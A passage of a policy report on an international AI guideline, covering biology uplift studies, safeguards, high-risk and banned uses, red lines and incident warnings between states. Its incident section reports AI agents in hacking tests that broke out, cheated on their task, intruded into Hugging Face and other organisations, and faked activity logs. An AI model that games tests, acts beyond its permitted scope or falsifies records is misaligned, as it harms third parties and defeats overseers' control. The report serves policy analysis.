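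Developers have tended to act before they were sure. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In July 2025, for instance, it warned that its ChatGPT Agent could help novices create biological threats (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*). This rule is sensible for irreversible harm, but it means that a company's announcement that a model has crossed the threshold may reflect uncertainty more than evidence.

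### What the uplift studies found

By early 2025, models were already doing very well on written tests. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Two larger studies then examined whether models from 2025 help real people: *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

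| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices: 10 from outside science and engineering, 47 with technical backgrounds and programming experience | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates |
| Comparison group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Task | Eight sets of written and computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest | Five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus, over eight weeks |
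| Result | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | 5.2 percent completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6 percent without |

In the written study, novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that the novices were as capable as the experts. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who had their help, which suggests that the novices didn't know how to use them well.

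In the laboratory trial, only four of 77 people with AI and five of 76 without it finished. The researchers had expected about 40 percent and 19 percent to finish, respectively. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore also combined the results across all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI slightly reduced success) to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

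One explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because they could watch someone do the work. Novices may also fail to notice a wrong answer that an expert would reject.

A later analysis makes this explanation less reassuring. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. The original paper had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded. The new analysis found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 percent instead of 21. Many of the others had received bad advice, and 2026 models no longer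 make several of those mistakes. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about the models available in December 2026. It also excluded buying materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which would make a real attempt harder. Neither study tested trained biologists using AI, so they provide little evidence about the expert thresholds.

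It is also unclear how much a given uplift would raise the danger to the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is only a judgement, but it suggests why a guideline should not treat a laboratory result as a direct measure of risk.

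Written tests are most useful for ruling danger out. If a model cannot answer questions about a procedure, it probably can't guide a novice through it. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a novice would ask the right questions, recognise a mistake or carry out the work. OpenAI makes the same distinction about its own tests. The best models now pass so many written tests that the tests are becoming less useful for ruling danger out.

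Laboratory trials are more realistic but too slow to use for every release decision. An eight-week trial takes twice the 20 business days of testing that the EU code suggests, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their trial ended. A guideline could use written tests to determine when a developer adds safeguards, and have government institutes jointly run occasional laboratory trials to check whether those tests are still a good guide.

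### Measures a guideline could name

Anthropic's safeguards for models that may help novices include separate programs that check for dangerous content, attempts by experts to break these defences, and rewards for outsiders who get round them. Such measures need regular testing because they can be weaker than they look. In Zhang and colleagues' study, nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from the models, despite the safeguards. But stricter filters also block more people who work on vaccines or diagnose disease.

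Vetted access can reduce the burden on scientists. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters, and concluded from its five cases that developers need information about a user's institution as well as the account. Checking institutions is easier in biology than in cybersecurity, because most people who need to work with dangerous organisms belong to an institution with a safety committee and a suitable laboratory. But belonging to a respected institution does not prove peaceful intent. The Soviet biological weapons programme used civilian research institutes as cover, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

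Vetting could also revive an old dispute. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise one another the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and some developing countries have long complained that Western export controls break this promise. If American companies decided which foreign biologists could use the best models, these countries would have a similar complaint. National science academies or health agencies could instead confirm researchers' credentials, using criteria published in the guideline.

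Controls on training data apply before a model is trained, so they can also reach open-weight models. Bettelheim and Owens report experts' concern about data that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, such as how easily it spreads. A model trained without such data may be less able to design something dangerous. However, someone who obtains the data later can train an open model on them, and nobody can recall data that are already public. Controls could also slow scientists who need to share information quickly during an outbreak. The most practical control would probably cover a small amount of newly produced, especially sensitive data, which approved researchers could use on secure computers.

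Assessing biological models before they are built could cover those that chatbot rules miss. INHR, a non-profit that runs a dialogue between American, Chinese and other experts, suggests that governments consider this in its *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). Before paying for training, a research team would describe the data it plans to use, what the model should be able to do and how it will release the model. Funders and universities already review research plans, so they could review these descriptions without a new international body. A team may not be able to predict everything its model will do, so it would need to repeat the assessment before release.

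Testing these models can itself be dangerous. If confirming a suspected danger in the laboratory could create a dangerous organism, INHR advises testers to use safe substitutes instead. It also recommends testing AI models together with the robots and other tools they can operate.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders works outside the AI model. Laboratories can order DNA by sending a genetic sequence to a manufacturer. Manufacturers that screen orders check who the customer is and compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms. This can stop an attacker regardless of which model supplied the design, so it is the best complement to safeguards that users can remove. INHR recommends that government policies cover DNA manufacturers, their customers and the makers of machines that produce DNA in a user's own laboratory.

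Many large DNA suppliers already screen orders voluntarily, but an attacker needs only one that does not. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points to gaps in American rules on DNA screening. AI may also make screening less effective, because researchers cited by Bettelheim and Owens warned that current models can create sequences that evade the software. A guideline should therefore recommend checking customers' identities and updating screening software as biological models improve.

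Screening may be the easiest of these measures for rival governments to support. Each country is safer when suppliers in other countries screen, and screening doesn't require governments to limit their own developers or agree on which AI models are dangerous.

### The Tianjin guidelines as a precedent

Chinese and Western experts have already worked together on a voluntary code to prevent the misuse of biology. In 2021, Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies, produced the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists. The ten principles include obeying the law, training staff, supervising research and taking care over what to publish. Universities and governments can use them to write or improve their own codes.

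The ten principles leave the hardest questions, including the detailed rules, to each institution. They do not define a forbidden experiment or need to include anything that would help an attacker. But because each institution sets its own rules, a university could adopt all ten and change very little.

The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the guidelines, but members of the Biological Weapons Convention did not adopt them at their 2022 review conference, although China had promoted them there. Endorsements do not show how many institutions have rewritten their codes, let alone whether any scientist has dropped or changed a risky project. The guidelines are evidence that Chinese and American experts can agree on a text, but weaker evidence that the text works.

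That cooperation has since extended to AI. The Tianjin and Johns Hopkins centres endorsed INHR's recommendations in December 2025, as did organisations from Russia, India and Europe. They supported safety tests before release, thresholds based on what a model can do, and attention to both general-purpose and biological models. INHR cites the Tianjin guidelines as a useful precedent. None of the endorsers was a government or a leading AI developer, but they include experts whom both the US and Chinese governments could ask to help draft the biological part of a guideline.

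## How to define high-risk and forbidden uses

The cyber and biological limits concern what a model can help an attacker do. But a model can also cause serious harm without an attacker, if an organisation gives it an unsuitable job or supervises it badly. A high-risk use is an application that needs stricter treatment because of the harm it could do, whatever model it runs on. A forbidden use is one that no safeguard would make acceptable.

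### One model in two jobs

Suppose a large employer uses a frontier model to screen job applications, and an electricity company lets the same model open and close switches on the power grid. The developer's tests of the model's cyber and biological abilities apply equally to both, so a capability threshold doesn't separate the two uses.

Accuracy alone doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose the hiring model wrongly rejects 200 of every 10,000 qualified applicants. This is unfair to them, especially if most belong to one ethnic group, and few will ever learn why they were rejected. If the grid model makes 500 switching decisions a day and gets one in 10,000 dangerously wrong, its error rate is 200 times lower. But it still makes a dangerous mistake about every 20 days, and any of these could cut off a hospital's power. The employer needs checks for bias and a way for applicants to appeal.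 The electricity company needs engineers who can override the model, and physical limits on what it can switch.

A guideline needs rules on both uses and frontier models. A criminal could use a model to attack the grid even if the electricity company had never bought it, and only limits on the model and its release address that danger. Rules on use are still needed because an employer can discriminate with a cheap, old model that is below every threshold for frontier models. The two sets of rules also place duties on different parties, since the developer knows most about the model and the customer knows most about the task.

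### Lists of high-risk uses

The simplest way to define high-risk uses is to list them. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. It includes both jobs in the example, since it covers systems that filter job applications and "safety components" in the supply of electricity. A company can look up its product in the list, and two regulators will usually agree on whether it is high-risk.

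There are still disputes about borderline cases. For instance, it was unclear whether software that balances a grid to save money counted as a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition in July 2026 to exclude software that only improves performance or convenience, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. The grid software would still count under that exception.

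General-purpose models are harder to fit into a list because the EU classifies a system by its intended purpose, and these models have thousands. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose treating a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising promotes them. A customer who gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose can also take on the provider's duties. An international guideline could simplify this rule by making whoever chooses a use responsible for it.

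South Korea's list is part of a law that took effect on 22 January 2026 (Eichen, *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*). The law has a separate track for frontier models. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the law defines "high-impact AI" as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in any of ten areas, including energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, medical devices, hiring, loans and school assessment. The government can add other areas by presidential decree. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* reports that civil society groups considered the resulting regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry complained that it would hurt competitiveness.

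Lists also become outdated. The European Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas, so adding a new kind of use, such as AI companionship, might require new legislation.

The EU's experience also shows that listing high-risk uses is easier than explaining how to comply with the rules for them. The rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, will follow on 2 August 2028. Neither the employer nor the electricity company in the example would have to follow the high-risk rules yet. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards explaining how to comply. According to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August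 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act's demands excessive and argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only delayed the problem. An international guideline that listed high-risk uses without saying what to do about them would also leave companies without a clear way to follow it.

### Tests of severity and reversibility

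A guideline can instead give a test for deciding whether a use is high-risk. Article 7 of the EU AI Act sets out eleven criteria for adding uses to Annex III. They include how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether those people can opt out, whether a human can override the system, and how easy the outcome is to reverse.

The reversibility criterion in Article 7 does little to distinguish between candidate uses. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, and the Commission can only add uses that threaten one of these, so nearly every candidate gets the same result. A more practical test would be whether the operator could notice a mistake and undo it before anyone suffered lasting harm. An employer that keeps rejected applications can often reopen them a week later, but a patient may die in a blackout before the operator restores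 power.

The Korean government combines a list of areas with a test of significance. *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), by the Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, describes how a company first checks whether its system is in a listed area and then whether its effect on people is significant. Significance depends on how essential the affected rights are and how much the system increases the risk to them. A company that is unsure can ask the science ministry. The EU similarly exempts some listed systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. Both approaches avoid burdening software that only sorts applications by date, for example. However, the company first judges its own product, and it has an interest in finding the effect insignificant.

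In September 2025, TC260, China's main standards committee for AI, published its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it grades risk by application, level of intelligence and scale of use, with five grades from "low" to "extremely serious". The 2024 version sorted risks by type but, as DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) pointed out, had no risk levels like the EU's. Version 2.0 is not binding, and Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that regulators in each sector are supposed to adapt the grading to their own field.

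The Chinese framework combines the dangers of a model and its use in one grade. The employer's and the electricity company's systems would rate the same on intelligence but could differ on application and scale. Regulators can therefore flag a model with modest capabilities if millions of people depend on it. But a single grade does not show whether the model or the way people use it needs fixing, and regulators in two sectors could grade similar systems differently.

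A non-binding guideline is probably better off starting with a short list of uses, because no regulator or court can settle disagreements about a test. A test of severity and reversibility would be most useful later, for deciding what to add to the list.

### Bans on a few uses

The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the law, lists nine forbidden practices. Eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025:

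- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unfair treatment
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
- recognising emotions in workplaces and schools
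- using biometric data to infer certain protected characteristics
- identifying people remotely in public places, in real time, for law enforcement

The ninth ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people made without their consent.

Most of these bans are narrower than they sound. The ban on crime prediction covers only systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits. Systems that also use other evidence count as high-risk. Police can still identify people in real time for purposes such as finding a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

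The ninth ban is the most useful model for a frontier guideline, because its drafters had to deal with general-purpose image generators. A developer breaks it by selling a system that is intended to make the banned images, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly make them if the developer hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent this. A user breaks it by using any system to make them. The developer therefore has to guard against the forbidden use but doesn't have to remove every related ability from the model. The weak point is the word "reasonable", which regulators will have to interpret case by case.

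Bans are easy to explain and require no grading, but they work only for uses that nearly every signatory already rejects. Each exception makes a ban harder to check.

### What the EU, South Korea and China agree on

| Use | European Union | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling a power grid | High-risk if a failure endangers safety | High-impact if the effect is significant | Graded by sector regulators |
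| Screening job applicants | High-risk | High-impact if the effect is significant | Graded by sector regulators |
| Facial recognition by police | Real-time use in public banned, with exceptions; other remote identification high-risk | High-impact in criminal investigations | Allowed for public security |
| Political content | High-risk if meant to influence votes | Not a listed area | Binding controls on what services may generate |
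| Sexual images made without consent | Banned | A crime | Illegal under wider rules against pornography |

All three governments recognise that risk depends on both the system and where people use it. EU law also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, Korean companies have to provide for human intervention where necessary, and the Chinese framework calls for humans to keep final authority over decisions at critical stages. A guideline could therefore ask any organisation that uses a frontier model in critical infrastructure to ensure that a trained person can override it.

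A ban on sexual images of children and of people who have not consented is the most likely to attract wide support. In 2025 the United States made it a crime to publish such images of real people, including AI-generated ones. Governments' reasons differ, since China restricts pornography in general while the EU stresses consent, but they can sign the same guideline for different reasons.

These jurisdictions differ much more on surveillance. EU law restricts what the police themselves may do. Chinese rules in force since June 2025 limit how businesses use facial recognition but allow cameras in public places where public security requires them. South Korea classifies police use of biometric data as high-impact but does not ban it.

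In 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states, including China, adopted a non-binding recommendation against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The United States was not a member at the time. The text does not define mass surveillance, so a government can endorse it and still argue that its own cameras are a proportionate response to crime. This precedent suggests that states could accept similar wording again, but that it would change little without a definition, which they probably would not agree on.

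Limits on speech are even harder to agree on. Sheehan and Singer describe control of politically sensitive content as the main reason for China's binding AI rules. Under its 2023 rules, public generative AI services have to uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. The 2024 version of China's framework also listed "cognitive warfare" among its risks. The EU restricts AI that manipulates people or sways elections, but does not require chatbots to support the government's values. If a guideline banned "manipulation", a European official might apply the ban to an app that tricks vulnerable users into harmful purchases, while a Chinese official might apply it to an app that generates criticism of the Communist Party.

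A global guideline should probably leave out political content. If drafters want to cover manipulation, they should define it by the technique, such as posing as a real person, and not by the message. Leaving out surveillance and speech would mean that the guideline does not address some of the worst ways a government can use AI against its own citizens. Human rights groups could reasonably object that the guideline makes those governments look responsible. Democracies could address these uses in a separate text of their own.

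### What the United States and China have agreed about weapons

Rivals can sometimes agree to forbid one use while disagreeing about most others. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their official accounts of the meeting, which makes it firmer than most informal understandings.

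The commitment also required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its nuclear weapons. It does not cover AI that detects an incoming attack or recommends a response. A president with ten minutes to decide might approve whatever the system recommends, and would still formally be in control. The two leaders also did not agree on any way to check compliance, which would mean examining some of each country's most secret systems.

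Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the much wider subject of AI in military decisions in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". He later said that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

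These statements do not set the same limit. Suppose a warship's AI system shoots down an incoming drone without asking anyone. This would break a rule that humans take part in any military decision, but probably not one that covers only major operations. Other words are just as open:

| Undefined words | A narrow reading | A broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Major" action | The start of a war or a large strike | Any attack that could kill people |
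| Human "involved" | An officer approves the mission in advance | A person approves each target |
| "Military decisions" | Decisions to attack | Also intelligence, warnings and cyber operations |
| "Autonomous" | Nobody can stop the system | Nobody approves each action |

Bessent's description is an American official's summary, and Chinese officials might word it differently. At the same gathering, Xi spoke more broadly of keeping AI under human control. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

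Earlier positions taken by the United States and China suggest that both would prefer narrow readings. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not always mean that a person approves each target. In a 2022 paper, China proposed to prohibit only weapons that combine several features, including being impossible to stop after launch. At the 2025 talks on autonomous weapons, as Bruun and colleagues describe, both countries insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of these weapons, although most states wanted to remove it. Most states also supported a new phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but the United States argued that such control was useful guidance, not an existing legal requirement.

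A guideline on frontier models could repeat the nuclear sentence almost word for word, since both governments have already accepted it. It should not build on the Shenzhen understanding until the two governments publish a text, because each could otherwise claim that the guideline supports its own reading.

### Proposals for red lines

Scientists and campaigners want governments to go further. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. As of early December 2026, governments have not reached one.

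The call's organisers suggested examples of prohibitions, though the call itself did not fix a list. Some would prohibit uses: lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, social scoring, AI that pretends to be human, and giving AI control of nuclear launches. Others would prohibit models that help people build weapons of mass destruction, models that copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and models that people cannot shut down. They also suggested banning the uncontrolled release of cyberattack agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

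The main objection is that many of these lines are too vague to test. It is unclear how much improvement is "significant", or whether a manager who approves a year-long research project has authorised every change a model makes to its successor. Even the alarming OpenAI breakouts of July 2026 might not have crossed the suggested line on cyberattacks, because the company had not released the models and the outside target was a platform for sharing AI models, not a power grid.

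Supporters can reply that most prohibitions begin with a principle and technical experts work out the tests later. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, combines a general ban on chemical weapons with detailed lists of chemicals for inspectors. Some of this technical work has begun for AI. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests for separate steps of self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and copying model weights.

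This reply is convincing for self-replication and resistance to shutdown, which testers can study in a closed environment. It is much weaker for mass surveillance, because governments disagree about what to forbid and testing cannot resolve that disagreement.

Precise lines can also be too strict for governments to adopt. In March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed, among other red lines, that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. Read strictly, that line might already rule out GPT-6.2 Astra, given its results on the British test network, and governments are unlikely to adopt a line that would require them to withdraw leading products. A line against releasing such a model without adequate safeguards, worded like the EU's ninth ban, would be easier to adopt and would still apply as models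 improve.

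## How states would warn each other of serious incidents

A warning clause would ask a government to alert others when an AI model has caused, or may soon cause, serious harm outside its borders. This may be the easiest part of a guideline to agree on because a state can send a warning without giving up any capability, whereas the limits described so far require a developer to hold back a model or a government to give up a use. In return, the state learns of its rivals' accidents early enough to protect its own networks, and is less likely to mistake one for an attack.

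Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that the US and China can set up an alert system without trusting each other first, as long as they acknowledge that they share some vulnerabilities (quoted in Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a different order to the UN Security Council in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he would start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify promises, and only then set up a global alert system. Two governments can exchange warnings long before they can check each other's promises, though his order may be right for a worldwide system.

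### AI agents that left their tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet during tests of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face. They were mostly trying to cheat on the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it had found no tampering with its public models and had informed law enforcement, but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and told the public the next. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

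The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models entered the systems of three organisations, in the earliest cases in April. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's real data. Anthropic had found all three cases by 24 July, sent notices on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed the intrusions.

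Meta soon disclosed a break-in too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the testing firm Irregular had made the same mistake in Meta's and Anthropic's tests, so an early warning from any of the three could have helped the others.

Some cases crossed borders. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, and Mission Local says this became public only when Reuters reported it more than three months later. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened records tied to individual patients. The German Marshall Fund also lists Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, among the models that acted outside the intended scope of their tests.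 So neither the US nor China can assume that only the other will have embarrassing incidents to report.

With a timely warning, Hugging Face would have known whose agents it was fighting, and OpenAI could have stopped them at the source. Hugging Face could also have received help. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders only after the two companies had connected the incidents. Warning Anthropic's victims would have been harder, because Anthropic did not know until late July that it had anything to tell them.

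### What existing reporting rules require

The closest precedent between states comes from nuclear power. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout before the Soviet government had announced an accident. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a binding treaty that the Soviet Union and the United States both signed.

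The planned US-China channel is much less developed. Trump and Xi agreed to create it at their September summit, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed it days earlier for incidents that threaten national security. The proposal left out chip export controls. EconoTimes found that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), a notice for an event on 23 November, still describes the two countries as "moving forward" with it.

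The EU code and California's law are more detailed, but they cover when a developer has to inform a regulator, not when a government should inform another state.

| | US-China channel | Nuclear convention | EU code | California law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | "Serious" incidents, undefined | A radioactive release that could affect safety in another state | Disrupted infrastructure, serious cyber breaches, deaths and other serious harm | Four kinds of incident, most involving injury, death or catastrophic harm |
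| Who reports | Either government | The state where the accident happened | The developer | The developer |
| Deadline | "Prompt" | "Forthwith" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives it | The other government | Affected states, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
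| What follows | Not stated | Updates, and answers to other states' questions | Regular updates and a final report | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |

A California official told legislators in August that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" under the state's law, Mission Local reports. The law firm O'Melveny lists four kinds of incident that the law covers. One, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. Outside investigators found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The law exempts evaluations designed to bring out such deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so California could perhaps have read the exemption more narrowly. OpenAI has since asked the state to toughen the law, The Next Web reports.

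The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cyber breaches fits the case better. But it is doubtful whether the code covers the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never meant to sell it.

### Writing the clause

The definition of an incident should include those that happen during tests and those that injure no one, since excluding either group would leave out most of the cases from 2026. A government could report any incident in which a model entered non-public systems in another country without permission. It could also report a danger that has not yet crossed a border but easily could, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights or an agent that its developer cannot stop. Failed attempts would not count as incidents.

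Grading incidents as urgent or routine would help contact officers decide what to do first. An incident would be urgent if it was still going on, or if it affected critical infrastructure or a service that many countries use. Hugging Face would count as such a service, because developers all over the world download models from it. The Australian case would probably be routine once the model had stopped. Drafters could borrow from a scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), which puts three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 for loss of control.

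Governments will not agree to report their own hacking operations. The nuclear convention deals with a similar problem by making notice of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. An AI clause could do the same for military and intelligence systems, although an escaped military agent is the kind another state would be most likely to mistake for an attack.

Developers usually learn of an incident first, but they shouldn't decide alone whether to warn other states. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced a security alert to agents in the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents entered Hugging Face two weeks later. Under the clause, a developer would report a suspected incident to a national contact point, such as its country's AI institute or cyber agency, and officials would decide whether to tell other states. If officials could not rule out a reportable incident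 by the deadline, they would send a notice and withdraw it later if necessary.

This requires companies to cooperate. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Lim and Kok, thinks the American proposal is missing the private sector. The US government could add to its existing voluntary testing agreements with developers a promise to report incidents.

The deadline should run from when a developer has good reason to think its model was involved, even if it is still investigating. For urgent incidents, the developer might have 6 hours to tell its own government, which would then have 18 hours to tell other governments. Reports of routine incidents could wait five days, as under the EU code.

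A first notice can be short. It would give the time of the incident, the developer, the countries and types of system affected, whether the incident is over, whether the sending government believes it was an accident, and a person to call. It would also list the addresses and accounts that the agents used, so that other organisations could search their records for them. It would leave out the model's test scores and the method of attack. If the agents used an unfixed software flaw, the developer should report it to the software's maker rather than describe it in the notice, because a foreign government could exploit the flaw before anyone fixed it.

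The notice would go to a single contact point, staffed at all hours, in each affected country, and urgent notices would go to every participating state. A UN directory of cyber contact points, opened in 2024, could supply many of the names. Regular drills are also important. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

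Incident reports should stay confidential only for a limited time. The nuclear convention lets states freely use the information they receive unless the sender gave it in confidence. For AI, it is safer to keep reports confidential by default at first, then publish a summary once the affected organisations have repaired their systems. California's law, as published by CounselStack, allows only staff who need to know to see reports on internal use, and the clause could include the same restriction.

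The receiving government could use a notice to warn organisations at risk, search for damage and ask questions. It would promise not to exploit the information in its own operations or treat the notice alone as an admission of fault. It could still investigate and act on evidence it found itself.

### The Hugging Face case, hour by hour

OpenAI published a detailed log of the incident, which makes it possible to test the clause against real times.

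| Time (UTC) | What happened | What the clause would require |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July, 19:50 | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service | A precautionary report to the US contact point |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract internal data from Hugging Face | Nothing, because OpenAI doesn't know |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents start running commands on Hugging Face's servers | Nothing, for the same reason |
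| 16 July | Hugging Face describes the attack but can't identify the model | The US contact point asks developers and other states whether the agents are theirs |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert reveals unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI checks for outside victims |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs | The same check continues |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face and tells the company | The 24 hours begin |
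| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | The notice to other states is due |

A 24-hour deadline alone would have achieved almost nothing, since OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly about as quickly. The question on 16 July would have helped more. If OpenAI had searched its test records that day, it might have stopped the agents three days earlier, before they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI did contact Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The clause should therefore allow the victim's government to send the first notice, even when nobody knows who is responsible.

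The question would have mattered more if the victim had been Chinese. Investigators in Beijing would have seen thousands of rapid, coordinated actions that led back to American computers, and they would have had no explanation for at least four days. A message from Washington would have given them a reason to wait and something to check, though it would not have proved that the attack was an accident.

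By OpenAI's account, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator-level control across several clusters in under 13 hours. That was too fast for any diplomatic channel to have stopped the intrusion itself, so companies need to be able to call each other within minutes.

Some developers already share information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list includes a March 2025 agreement among its members to exchange information on threats and vulnerabilities, and May 2026 guidance on incident reporting. It is hard to tell how well this works. Anthropic and OpenAI are both members, but Anthropic began its review on 23 July in response to OpenAI's public statement, more than two weeks after OpenAI had opened its first internal incident. The Forum's members are all American, so a warning from Moonshot, a Chinese developer, would need another route.

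### How the clause could fail

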